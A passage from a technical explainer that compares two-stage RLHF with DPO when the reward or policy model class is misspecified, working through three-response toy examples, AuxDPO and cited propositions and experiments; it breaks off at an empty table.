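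Like the policy from the matched narrow case, this one wrongly makes a3 more likely than a1. RLHF still produces it because a1 and a3 together make up only a third of the policy's responses, and moving probability to a2 improves the RLHF objective more than correcting the order of a1 and a3 would.

DPO's result depends on which pairs people compared:

| Comparisons used by DPO | θ | Policy | Expected reward | Objective |
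|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a2 with a3 | −2.00 | (0.016, 0.867, 0.117) | 1.750 | 1.092 |
| Only a1 with a2 | −0.50 | (0.186, 0.506, 0.307) | 1.199 | 1.121 |
| All pairs equally | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 1.167 | 1.109 |
| Ten times as many of a1 with a3 as of each other pair | 0.40 | (0.472, 0.212, 0.316) | 0.896 | 0.844 |
| Only a1 with a3 | 1.00 | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | 0.845 | 0.579 |

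Every row uses the same true rewards and unlimited data. In the first row, DPO has a higher expected reward than RLHF, but it moves so far from the reference policy that its objective value is lower. RLHF is guaranteed to do best only on the objective it maximizes.

With some mixture of comparisons, DPO would learn the same policy as RLHF. In this example, people would have to compare a2 with a3 about five times as often as each of the other pairs. A developer couldn't choose that mixture in advance without knowing the rewards.

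### How DPO can end up below the reference policy

The last two rows of the table are worse than not training at all. The expected reward of a policy in the narrow class is

(e^θ + 2e^(−θ)) / (e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1),

which is below 1, the reference policy's value, exactly when θ is positive. Putting θ = 0 into the DPO condition shows when that happens. DPO moves in the wrong direction if the number of a1–a3 comparisons exceeds twice the number of a1–a2 comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of a2–a3 comparisons. If the other two pairs are equally common, a ratio of about 3.65 to 1 is enough. At exactly that ratio, DPO stays at the reference policy.

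With only a1–a3 comparisons, DPO returns θ = 1, which gives nearly the lowest expected reward of any policy in the narrow class. The minimum is about 0.845, at θ = 1.005.

This is the failure in Proposition 3 of Gopalan and colleagues, which states that DPO can favor the second-best response, lower the probability of the best one, and reduce expected reward below that of the reference policy. The proposition assumes a large β, but the example works for any β because, as noted earlier, the paper's linear approximation is exact for log-linear policies. The data fix βθ near 1, so θ is positive regardless of β.

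The example rules out several other explanations for DPO's failures. Sampling noise and poor optimization can't be the cause, because data are unlimited and DPO reaches its exact minimum. Missing coverage can't be the cause either, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. Gopalan and colleagues also distinguish the failure from likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of a preferred response. In the accounts they cite, the probabilities of both responses in a pair move in the same direction, but the gap between them still widens in favor of the preferred response. In this example, the better response becomes less likely and the worse one more likely.

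If the reward is accurate and the policy class contains the reference policy, the RLHF policy's expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero, so its objective equals its expected reward. The RLHF policy's objective is at least that high, and its expected reward is at least its objective because the KL penalty is never negative.

### Unbalanced data also affects the reward model

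RLHF also needs comparisons involving a2. If people compare only a1 with a3, a wide reward model that starts from zero weights learns the rewards (1, 0, 0). The second stage then returns θ = 0.60, as shown earlier. The expected reward is 0.866, so RLHF also does worse than the reference policy.

The two methods differ when the data contain some comparisons of every pair, but in unequal numbers. The wide reward model can match every observed win rate, so with enough data it recovers the true rewards despite the imbalance, which only makes the estimates noisier. Suppose 60 comparisons are split 5, 5 and 50, as in one of the tests by Gopalan and colleagues, with the 50 on a1–a3. The true lead of a2 over a3 is 2, and the standard large-sample formula gives the fitted lead a standard error of 0.84. With 20 comparisons on each pair, the standard error would be 0.50. Collecting more data in the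 same proportions shrinks this noise toward zero, but DPO's θ stays near 0.40.

### An example in which DPO never moves

Shi and colleagues state the general comparison in their Proposition 3. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy, the RLHF policy scores at least as high as the DPO policy on the KL-regularized objective. This half of the result follows from the definitions, because with unlimited data RLHF learns the true reward and picks the policy in the class that maximizes the objective, and DPO's policy is in the same class.

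The other half is an example with a strict gap. It has three responses with rewards (r, r, 0), a uniform reference policy, and features in which a3 lies halfway between a1 and a2. The narrow feature has this property, so we can reuse the earlier calculation. With equal counts, the σ(r) terms cancel and the DPO condition reduces to

σ(2βθ) + σ(βθ) = 1,

whose only solution is θ = 0. DPO stays at the reference policy and gives a3 a probability of one third, however much people dislike it.

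The reason is that people are indifferent between a1 and a2. Any nonzero θ predicts a preference between them, and any gain in predicting one response's wins over a3 is lost in predicting the other's. RLHF can favor either a1 or a2 and move probability away from a3, because both have reward r.

The gap isn't there for every r. Near θ = 0 the KL-regularized objective is approximately

2r/3 + (r/9 − β/3)θ²,

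so moving away from the reference policy pays only if r is greater than 3β. For smaller r, the reference policy is the best in the class and both methods return it. The proof by Shi and colleagues looks at the limit of small β, where the condition holds.

Gopalan and colleagues object that this example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward. The symmetry explains why DPO doesn't move at all, but a large gap remains when the reward isn't symmetric. With rewards (13, 12, 0) and β = 1, people almost never choose a3, yet DPO returns θ = 0.32 and still gives a3 a probability of 0.32.

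### Better sampling may not help

Collecting new comparisons during training can bring DPO closer to the RLHF objective. Proposition 4 of Shi and colleagues gives an example in which this fails even with PILAF, a sampler designed for that purpose. The rewards are (12, 12, 0), β is 1, and the policy class limits θ to values between −2 and 2. The RLHF objective is highest at both limits. At θ = 2, the policy is (0.867, 0.016, 0.117) and the objective is 9.93. Online DPO with PILAF has only one stationary point, the reference policy, where the objective is 8.

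Suppose the current policy has θ = 2. Its implicit reward is 2 higher for a1 than for a3, although the true difference is 12, and 4 higher for a1 than for a2, although their true rewards are equal.

| Pair | Error in reward | Error in probability | Share of PILAF's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 over a2 | −4 | −0.48 | 44% |
| a1 over a3 | 10 | 0.12 | 55% |

The a1–a3 error is larger than the a1–a2 error in reward but smaller in probability. Raising θ above 2 would reduce the a1–a3 error, and lowering it below 2 would reduce the a1–a2 error. DPO's update lowers θ because it depends on the errors in probability. PILAF can't correct for this because, as noted earlier, its approximation can fail when the implicit reward fits poorly.

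The proposition only shows that a gap can remain. Shi and colleagues summarize it by saying that online DPO cannot bridge the gap, which is right for this example but too strong as a general statement. In the running example, online DPO earlier reached an objective of 1.152, almost equal to RLHF's 1.154.

RLHF could also have trouble with the symmetric example in practice. The gradient of the KL-regularized objective is zero at the reference policy, so exact gradient ascent starting there would stay there. The objective rises in both directions from that point, but sampling noise would first have to push the policy off it. The proposition avoids this difficulty by assuming that RLHF finds the best policy in the class.

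### What RLHF's advantage assumes

The general result assumes an accurately learned reward and exact optimization in the second stage. The running example shows roughly how much each assumption matters.

Suppose the reward model assigns the correct rewards to a1 and a3 but a reward other than 2 to a2. RLHF still achieves a higher objective value than DPO with equal counts as long as the fitted reward of a2 is between about 1.50 and 2.56. At 1.50, RLHF returns the same policy as DPO, and below that it does worse. RLHF can therefore do worse than DPO even when the reward model has the right features, if the data leave its weights badly estimated. The argument also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the rewards the developer wants to maximize.

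Exact optimization is harder to guarantee here than with shared features, where the policy class contained the Gibbs policy and the second-stage gradient vanished only at that policy. With the wide reward and the narrow policy, the objective at β = 0.1 has one peak of 1.89 at θ = −20, where the policy almost always picks a2, and another of 0.89 at θ = 10, where it almost always picks a1.

Gradient ascent from the reference policy reaches the higher peak, but from any θ above about 1.27 it reaches the lower one. The second stage could start in that range if a developer initializes it with a policy trained by DPO. If nearly all comparisons are between a1 and a3, DPO at β = 0.1 returns a θ near 10, which is at the lower peak. An accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the policy would produce a2 too rarely for the optimizer to learn from it. DPO's loss is convex in θ, so gradient descent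 on it can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

### AuxDPO: adding what the policy class lacks

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which keeps DPO's single training run but is meant to reach the RLHF policy. It starts from the linear approximation to the implicit reward described earlier. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, they describe the limit of large β as stretching the set of implicit rewards until it looks flat near the reference policy.

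Let θ0 be the reference policy's weights, let h = θ − θ0, and let s(x,y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) at θ0. The approximation replaces the implicit reward with βhᵀs(x,y). Expanding expected reward to first order in h and the KL penalty to second order gives

V ≈ constant + hᵀg − (β/2) hᵀCh,

where g is the average of r(x,y)s(x,y) under the reference policy and C is the average of s(x,y)s(x,y)ᵀ. The maximum is at

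h = C⁻¹g/β,

which is one step of a method known as natural policy gradient.

In this approximation, the reward affects the policy only through g. If we add a function δ(x,y) to the reward, and the average of δ(x,y)s(x,y) under the reference policy is zero, then g doesn't change, and neither does the policy. Gopalan and colleagues call the set of such functions the null space. It includes every term that depends only on the prompt, but when the policy class is narrow, it also includes reward differences that people's comparisons can detect.

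AuxDPO adds δ to the implicit reward in the DPO loss and fits θ and δ together, with δ restricted to the null space. Any reward can be written as βhᵀs plus some δ in the null space, so the combined model can match every comparison probability. The counts then no longer affect the result, as with the wide reward model. After training, the developer discards δ and keeps the policy.

In the running example, s is (1, −1, 0), and δ is in the null space when it has the same value on a1 and a2. The true rewards split into

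(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + 1.5 × (1, 1, 0).

The first part gives βθ = −0.5, and δ absorbs the second. Gopalan and colleagues ran this example with β = 1 and found θ = −0.50 both with equal counts and with the 5, 5 and 50 split. DPO gave −0.43 with equal counts and 0.40 with the split.

### How close AuxDPO gets to RLHF

AuxDPO removes the dependence on counts, but it doesn't reach the exact RLHF policy at β = 1, where θ is −0.995. Its guarantee, Proposition 9, holds only for sufficiently large β. The values of βθ in the running example show the pattern:

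| β | Two-stage RLHF | AuxDPO | DPO, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.00 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| 1 | −0.995 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| 10 | −0.526 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| 100 | −0.503 | −0.50 | −0.43 |

Both RLHF and AuxDPO can be read as least-squares regressions of the reward on the policy's features. AuxDPO weights the responses by their probabilities under the reference policy, while RLHF uses their probabilities under the policy it returns, which is why its answer changes with β. At β = 1, repeating the AuxDPO regression, each time with weights from the policy just found, gives −0.75, then −0.87, and eventually approaches −0.995.

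The large error at β = 0.1 has little effect in this example, because all three policies give a2 a probability above 0.98. The benefit of AuxDPO is clearer with unbalanced counts, where DPO gets the sign of θ wrong.

The null-space restriction is also a problem for large language models. AuxDPO needs a value of δ for both responses in every comparison, and the restriction imposes one equation per trainable parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the data have responses, so almost certainly only δ = 0 satisfies all the equations, which would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. The implementation for large models penalizes violations within each batch instead of forbidding them. It also adds a small term that favors larger δ and caps each entry of δ at 1. Proposition 9 doesn't cover this version. Part of this version's gains may come from absorbing mislabeled examples, which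 a free offset for each comparison can also do.

### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each. They also trained on preference pairs made from 80% of the MMLU-Pro data and tested on the rest. Besides DPO, they included IPO, described earlier, and DPOP, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty to keep the probability of preferred responses high.

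| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

AuxDPO leads DPO by 5 points when the training data come from the benchmark and by 12 points when they come from elsewhere. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO fell below the untrained model in some subjects. In law, its accuracy dropped from 27.25% to 23.61%, while AuxDPO reached 34.50%. A misspecified fit could cause this drop, but so could a mismatch between UltraFeedback and law questions.

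The paper also reports how often three models rank the preferred response above the rejected one on MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. It also used more memory, reserving about 81 GiB on most of the GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

The introduction presents AuxDPO as matching the performance of two-stage RLHF. The main tables show that AuxDPO beats DPO on these benchmarks, but they include no RLHF baseline. Testing whether AuxDPO matches RLHF would require training a reward model on the same comparisons and running the second stage on the same policy.

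## When the reward lacks features, and when both classes miss the truth

In the reverse case, the reward model has only the narrow feature and the policy has the wide ones. The policy class then contains the Gibbs policy of every linear reward, so the second stage of RLHF loses nothing. Any loss occurs in the first stage, where the reward model may be unable to express what people prefer.

### RLHF as DPO on fewer policies

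The earlier condition φ = Mψ + c holds here, but no matrix N leads back from φ to ψ. Since every reward still has a matching policy, the losses are equal:

L(ω) = L_DPO(π_θ) with θ = Mᵀω/β.

Fitting the reward thus minimizes the DPO loss over the policies with weights of the form Mᵀω/β, and the second stage returns the minimizer, so RLHF is DPO restricted to these policies. In the running example, the narrow feature is the first wide feature minus the second, so M = (1, −1) and the restriction is θ₂ = −θ₁.

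Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this as Theorem 3.1, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. For any subset of the rewards, RLHF returns the maximum-likelihood policy among those optimal for some reward in the subset. The theorem requires that the policy class contain the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward and that the subset contain the log-probabilities of the best restricted policy. If the policy class contains every Gibbs policy, as it does here, the second condition holds up to prompt-only terms.

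DPO searches the larger set, so it fits the comparisons in any data set at least as well as the reward model does, but that doesn't guarantee a better policy.

### When the smaller class contains the true reward

Suppose the true rewards are (1, −1, 0), which the narrow feature represents exactly. With unlimited data, both methods find the optimal policy. With n comparisons spread equally over the pairs and β = 1, the large-sample formula used earlier gives RLHF an average loss of 0.78/n on the regularized objective. DPO has an average loss of 1.49/n, almost twice as much, because DPO estimates two weights instead of one.

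Restricting the reward model can help even when the restriction is slightly wrong. If the true rewards are (1.1, −0.9, 0), the narrow reward model can't match them, and RLHF loses about 0.0009 even with unlimited data. But the narrow model's estimates are less noisy, so RLHF does better than DPO on average until n reaches roughly 800.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that a saving of this kind explains why RLHF often beats DPO in practice, even when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture. They hypothesize that training tends to find simple rewards, so RLHF in effect searches only the policies that are optimal for those rewards. In their summarization experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples almost as well as one of the policy's size, which suggests that a simple reward is enough for this task.

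The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage disappears with unlimited data. But the gap in win rate between online and offline DPO stayed at 10 to 12 points when they varied the number of comparisons. They conclude that the full data set is still far too small to determine the policy. A policy class that lacks features could produce the same pattern, since more data would not close that gap either.

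### The running example with a narrow reward

With the true rewards (1, 2, 0), the restriction is badly wrong. The reward model fits a weight of −0.426, as it did when both classes were narrow. The wide policy class contains the resulting Gibbs policy, so RLHF again returns (0.205, 0.481, 0.314). DPO recovers the optimal policy, (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), which achieves an objective of 1.309, compared with 1.109 for the RLHF policy.

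The second stage uses only the fitted reward, so it can't correct the wrong order of a1 and a3. This is an approximation error, which Wills and colleagues distinguish from finite-sample error in their analysis of DPO. DPO's average loss of about 1.49/n falls well below the 0.200 gap within a few dozen comparisons.

When the data is unbalanced, RLHF's result now also depends on how often people compare each pair, while DPO's no longer does, as long as they compare every pair.

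| Comparisons | β | Expected reward, RLHF | Expected reward, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 1 | 1.167 | 1.575 |
| All pairs equally | 0.1 | 1.972 | 2.000 |
| Ten times as many of a1 with a3 | 1 | 0.896 | 1.575 |
| Ten times as many of a1 with a3 | 0.1 | 0.982 | 2.000 |

Lowering β nearly closes the gap when the counts are equal, because the fitted reward still ranks the best response first. With unbalanced counts, the fitted reward wrongly ranks a1 first, so lowering β concentrates the policy on a1.

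### The general result for a realizable policy

Proposition 5 of Shi and colleagues shows that, with unlimited data, DPO reaches the optimal policy and RLHF can do no better when the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward class does not contain the true reward. The reward class doesn't have to be a smaller version of the policy class.

Their example of a strict gap reverses the earlier one, in which DPO stayed at the reference policy. The true rewards (r, r, 0), the reference policy and the features are the same, but now the reward model uses those features and the policy can be any distribution. The fit is the same one that left DPO at the reference policy, so the reward model gives all three responses the same reward, and RLHF stays at the reference policy. With r = 12 and β = 1, RLHF's objective is 8, while DPO reaches 11.59. DPO does better here for every positive r,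 whereas RLHF's advantage in the earlier example required r to exceed 3β.

Shi and colleagues also tested this case on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using a separate model as the true reward. They trained the full policy but weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. DPO outperformed RLHF, as the proposition predicts. But they used online DPO, with preferences on fresh responses taken from the true reward, while they trained the weak reward model on a fixed data set, so the two methods differed in their data as well as in their model classes.

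### A constant error for RLHF and a shrinking one for DPO

Nika and colleagues study a misspecified reward with finite data. They assume that some linear reward is within ε of the true reward on every prompt and response. Writing π* for the Gibbs policy of the true reward and π_θ* for its best log-linear approximation, they bound the gap in expected reward as follows, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors in the terms with n:

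- Theorem 6.1, for RLHF: G ≤ D + Λ_R √(d_R/n) + 2ε
- Theorem 6.2, for DPO: G ≤ D + Λ_P d_P/(βn) + min{2ε, constant × β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*)}

More data doesn't reduce the 2ε in the RLHF bound. For DPO, they propose letting β shrink like 1/√n, so the last term goes to zero as long as the KL divergence stays bounded. But the estimation term d_P/(βn) then shrinks only like d_P/√n, instead of d_P/n at a fixed β. A lower β also weakens the KL penalty's protection against poorly tested responses.

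The strength of the DPO bound depends on what the paper assumes about the optimal policy. In the section containing the theorems, the paper assumes that π* is log-linear. Then π_θ* equals π*, the KL divergence is zero, and DPO has no extra error at any β. This agrees with Proposition 5.

The proof in Appendix G instead allows π* to lie outside the log-linear class. In that case, lowering β may not help. By the earlier identity for V, π_θ* falls short of the best regularized objective by β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), and the KL divergence can grow fast enough to outweigh the smaller β. Suppose the policy has the narrow feature and the true rewards are (0, 0, 1). No policy in the class gives a3 a probability above one third, so the uniform policy is the best available at every β. Its shortfall is 0.12 at β = 1, rises to 0.56 at β = 0.1, and approaches two thirds as β goes to zero.

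The proof also reuses the estimation rate from Theorem 4.2, which applies when DPO converges to π_θ*. If the policy class misses π*, DPO generally converges to a different policy. In the running example with narrow policy features and β = 1, DPO approaches θ = −0.43, while the best weight is −0.995. The KL divergence between those two policies is about 0.09, regardless of how much data DPO uses.

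The RLHF theorem has a similar problem. Its proof assumes the fitted reward converges to the linear reward closest to the truth, but maximum likelihood converges to a reward that depends on how often each pair is compared, which can be much further away. With true rewards (1, 4, 0), a narrow reward model, wide policy features and β = 0.1, the closest narrow reward is off by 1.25 after the best constant shift, so 2ε is 2.5. But if people compare a1 with a3 twenty times as often as either other pair, the fitted weight is 0.54 and RLHF chooses a1 more than 99% of the time. It then loses 3.00 on the regularized objective, which is more than 2ε, even with unlimited data.

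Shi and colleagues derive a bound that avoids this problem by using the fitted reward. When the policy class contains every Gibbs policy, RLHF's loss is at most the largest error in any fitted reward difference. In this example the bound is 4.54, which is loose but correct. The same bound holds for DPO with its implicit reward.

### When both classes miss the truth

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical literature, concludes that which method does better depends on model expressiveness, the available data and misspecification. When both classes are misspecified, they still give equal policies if they match, as shown earlier. If one strictly contains the other, knowing which is larger isn't enough to predict the better method, because Shi and colleagues construct examples where two-stage RLHF does better and others where DPO does.

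Proposition 8 covers a larger policy class. In the example where RLHF wins, the true rewards are (1, 1, 0), β is 0.1 and the reference policy is uniform. The policy features put a3 halfway between a1 and a2, so DPO stays at the reference policy, whose objective is 2/3, or 0.667. The reward class contains only one reward, (0.1, −0.1, 0). RLHF has to use it and works as follows:

1. Dividing the rewards by β gives (1, −1, 0).
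2. Exponentiating and normalizing gives the policy (0.665, 0.090, 0.245).
3. The expected true reward is 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755.
4. The KL divergence from the uniform policy is 0.266, so the objective is 0.755 − 0.1 × 0.266 = 0.729.

RLHF beats DPO here even though its reward fits the comparisons slightly worse than a constant reward would, with an average loss of 0.696 instead of 0.693. The example is very contrived, because the reward class has only one member and so there is nothing to learn. The reward helps only because it happens to move probability away from a3. Any other nonzero multiple of it would also have beaten DPO.

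The opposite example for Proposition 8 is just as artificial. The reward class is the one from the Proposition 5 example, and the policy class contains every distribution except the optimal one. DPO can get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy, while RLHF stays at the reference policy.

Ordinary linear classes can produce both outcomes too. If the policy has the narrow feature and the reward model has no features, RLHF always returns the reference policy. In the running example with β = 1, that policy has an objective value of 1. DPO does better, at 1.109, when all pairs are compared equally often, but does worse, at 0.844, when a1 and a3 are compared ten times as often as the other pairs.

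Proposition 9 covers a larger reward class. In its examples, the true rewards are still (1, 1, 0), and the reward class contains the policy class's implicit rewards plus one more reward, (2, 2, 0). This extra reward exaggerates people's preferences but fits the comparisons better than any other in the class, so RLHF learns this reward. With the usual log-linear policies and β = 0.1, RLHF then reaches an objective of 0.890, while DPO stays at 0.667.

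To construct a case where DPO does better, they restrict the policy class to θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 20. Without the restriction, DPO's optimal difference would be zero, so it stops at 20, which happens to be the best value for the true reward. RLHF goes to about 40 because its learned reward is twice as large as the true one. They describe this as overfitting by the more expressive reward model. However, both policies choose a1 almost every time, so their objectives differ by less than 0.000005. The example proves that the ordering can reverse, but it gives no reason to expect a noticeable loss from a larger reward class.

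In all these cases, as Shi and colleagues note, the outcome depends on whether the fitted or the implicit reward leads to the better policy, and the size of the class doesn't determine that.

### Partly overlapping features

Their analysis leaves out classes that overlap only partly, where each can express something the other can't. This is easy to produce with linear features, for instance by giving the policy the narrow feature and the reward model a single indicator in the running example. With β = 1 and equal counts, DPO's objective is then 1.109 whichever indicator the reward model has.

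| Reward feature | Fitted rewards | RLHF policy | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of a1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.000 |
| Indicator of a2 | (0, 1.42, 0) | (0.100, 0.646, 0.254) | 1.154 |
| Indicator of a3 | (0, 0, −1.42) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.000 |

Both models have one feature in every row, but RLHF outperforms DPO only when the reward feature identifies the best response. With the indicator of a1, that response's losses to a2 cancel its wins over a3, so the reward model learns nothing. With the indicator of a3, the reward model learns that a3 is worst, but the policy can't make a3 less likely without favoring either a1 or a2 over the other. At β = 1, the gain from doing so is too small to justify the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the policy would move, but the fitted reward is the same for a1 and a2, so RLHF could just as easily favor the worse one.

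The classes in that table have only the constant reward in common. For a case with a shared feature, take two prompts, x1 and x2, each with the three responses and true rewards of the running example, and give each prompt its own weights. The reward model has the wide features at x1 and the narrow feature at x2, while the policy has the reverse. Both can therefore use the narrow feature at either prompt, and each class misses the truth at one prompt. With β = 1 and equal counts, the objectives come from the cases already solved:

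| Prompt | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| x1: wide reward, narrow policy | 1.154 | 1.109 |
| x2: narrow reward, wide policy | 1.109 | 1.309 |

RLHF beats DPO by 0.045 at x1 and trails it by 0.200 at x2, so it does better overall only if x1 makes up more than about 82% of the prompts. If people compare a1 with a3 ten times as often as each other pair, DPO falls to 0.844 at x1 and RLHF falls to 0.844 at x2. The threshold then drops to about 60%.

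## Why a shared language-model backbone does not give shared features

Developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same network, sometimes from the same checkpoint. This network, or backbone, turns any text into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and each model adds its own last layer. Even with a shared backbone, this setup differs from the setting of the equivalence, which has one feature map and two sets of weights, because the two last layers use different hidden states and a language model normalizes its probabilities at every token instead of once per response.

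### Two last layers on one network

Write h(s) for the hidden state after the text s. The reward model multiplies the hidden state after the complete response by one weight vector u:

r(x,y) = uᵀh(x,y).

The policy has a weight vector U(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. After the text s, it gives v a probability proportional to exp(U(v)ᵀh(s)). If s_t is the prompt plus all tokens before y_t, the log-probability of a whole response is

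log π(y|x) = Σ_t [ U(y_t)ᵀh(s_t) − log Z(s_t) ], where Z(s) = Σ_v exp(U(v)ᵀh(s)).

The first term in the bracket is linear in the weights, but its features pair each token with the hidden state before it, while the reward model uses only the hidden state at the end of the response. The normalizer for the first token depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Later normalizers also depend on the tokens already written, so once two responses diverge, their normalizers differ and do not cancel in the DPO loss.

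If every response is a single token, all the normalizers cancel and training either last layer is a logistic regression, but the features still differ. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with fixed hidden states. A comparison between two tokens changes only the weight vectors of those two tokens, so the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens missing from the training data stays at 50%. A linear head can rank these tokens correctly if their hidden states separate along the direction it learned from other responses.

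### What the policy has to encode

We can isolate the effect of the normalizers by giving both models the same features for each partial response, as Shi and colleagues do. The reward is then a sum over tokens, where adding token v to the text s at step t contributes r(s,v) = βθ_tᵀψ(s,v). The policy multiplies π_ref(v|s) by exp(θ_tᵀψ(s,v)) and normalizes at each step.

The best policy overall is still the Gibbs policy over complete responses. To find its next-token probabilities, divide the total probability of all responses that begin with s and v by the total for all responses that begin with s. This gives

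π*(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) × E[exp(r/β) | s,v] / E[exp(r/β) | s],

where E averages over the ways the reference policy could complete the text. Rewards for tokens already written come out of the averages as constant factors. What remains is the soft value of a partial response,

V(s) = β log E[exp(future reward/β) | s],

and taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(v|s)/π_ref(v|s)) = r(s,v) + V(s,v) − V(s).

The last term is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the normalization. But V(s,v) varies with the token. The reward model has to learn only r, while the policy has to learn r plus the soft value of what could follow. The soft value lies between the average future reward under the reference policy and the highest possible future reward. Unlike the reward model's target, it depends on both β and the reference policy.

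In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same relation from reinforcement learning. Summing it over a whole response cancels every soft value except V(x), which depends only on the prompt. They use this to prove that an unrestricted policy can represent any reward, even one that scores every token. The original derivation of DPO therefore still holds, but giving two restricted models the same features no longer guarantees that they can express the same preferences.

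### A two-token example

Suppose each response consists of two tokens, each 0 or 1. The reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and the reward is 2 for "1,1" and 0 for everything else. The two features are A, which equals 1 when the first token is 1, and B, which equals 1 when both tokens are 1. The policy uses A to choose the first token and B to choose the second.

The reward needs a weight of 0 on A and 2 on B. For the policy, a first token of 0 has a soft value of 0, because no reward can follow. After a first token of 1, the reference policy completes the rewarded response half the time, so the soft value is

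log(½ + ½e²) = log((1 + e²)/2) ≈ 1.43.

The policy therefore needs a weight of 1.43 on A, although the first token adds no reward by itself. The table shows the result of using the reward's weights in the policy instead. Implicit rewards are relative to "0,0".

| Response | Optimal policy | Its implicit reward | Policy with copied weights | Its implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
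| 0,1 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1,0 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.060 | −1.43 |
| 1,1 | 0.711 | 2 | 0.440 | 0.57 |

With copied weights, the policy gives "1,0" a 19% chance of beating "0,0", although people are indifferent between them. The normalizer after a first token of 1 subtracts 1.43 from both responses that begin with 1, and the weight on A adds it back.

If both models have both features, their classes still match. A policy with weights θ_A and θ_B has the same implicit reward, up to a constant, as a linear reward with

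ω_A = θ_A − log((1 + e^θ_B)/2) and ω_B = θ_B.

This map is one-to-one, so plain maximum likelihood still leads both methods to the same policy, but it is no longer a rescaling. At β = 0.5, for example, the optimal policy weights are 3.33 and 4, whereas doubling the β = 1 weights would give 2.87 and 4.

Now remove feature A from both models. They still share the same features, and the reward model can still represent the true reward. The policy, however, has to choose the first token at random. With unlimited comparisons spread equally over the six pairs, the methods disagree:

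| Policy | θ_B | Probability of 1,1 | Expected reward | Regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| DPO | 1.13 | 0.378 | 0.756 | 0.687 |
| Two-stage RLHF | 2.00 | 0.440 | 0.881 | 0.717 |
| Optimal, with feature A | 2.00 | 0.711 | 1.422 | 0.954 |

DPO learns a smaller θ_B because raising it also lowers the probability of "1,0" relative to the responses that begin with 0. Fitting the reward in RLHF doesn't involve this tradeoff.

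The DPO loss is also no longer convex. For a single comparison in which "0,0" beats "1,0", the loss is log(1 + 2/(1 + e^θ_B)). This falls from log 3 toward 0 as θ_B rises, but a convex function bounded on the whole real line must be constant.

Encoding soft values also helps assign credit to individual tokens. In the optimal policy, a first token of 1 has an implicit reward of 0.48 because it makes the final reward possible. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues shows an example from a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary, and both errors showed up in the token-by-token implicit rewards, although the training labels compared only whole summaries. This was a qualitative check on selected examples.

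### Restricting a real policy

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size because its target is harder. They see this as one reason developers can use small reward models but need larger policies.

They tested the effect of a restricted policy on GPT-2 Large with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, and three random seeds per setting. Another GPT-2 Large model, trained to score harmlessness, served as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of the network's blocks. RLHF used the true reward directly, so it had no estimation error. Online DPO used exact preference probabilities computed from the same reward. RLHF did better than online DPO with the partly frozen policy, as their theory predicts.

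But better results from RLHF don't by themselves show that the policy is misspecified. When they trained the whole policy and multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF did clearly better at the larger scales, even though they assume this policy can represent the optimum. The second stage of their RLHF minimized the squared error between true and implicit reward differences, while online DPO used the logistic loss, which hardly distinguishes between large differences. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how the two losses behave during training.

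They also restricted both models, freezing half of the policy and weakening the reward model as in the test described earlier. RLHF then did worse than online DPO, which they attribute to the weak reward model. But the two methods also differed in their data, as they did in the earlier test.

### When only a few features matter

Soft values can also increase the amount of data that DPO needs. Theorem 10 of Shi and colleagues concerns responses of two tokens, y₁ and y₂, with d features per step. The true reward is

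β[ωᵀψ(y₁) + first entry of ψ(y₁,y₂)],

and only k of the d entries of ω are nonzero. They design the features so that the soft value after y₁ is βνᵀψ(y₁) plus a constant, where the vector ν can have all d entries nonzero. The first-token weights are therefore ω for the reward and ω + ν for the policy. A statistical method that looks for a few nonzero weights can help the reward model but not the policy.

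The theorem measures error as the average squared error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. The last column is an example with d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10 million comparisons, and it ignores constants.

| Method | Order of the error bound | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
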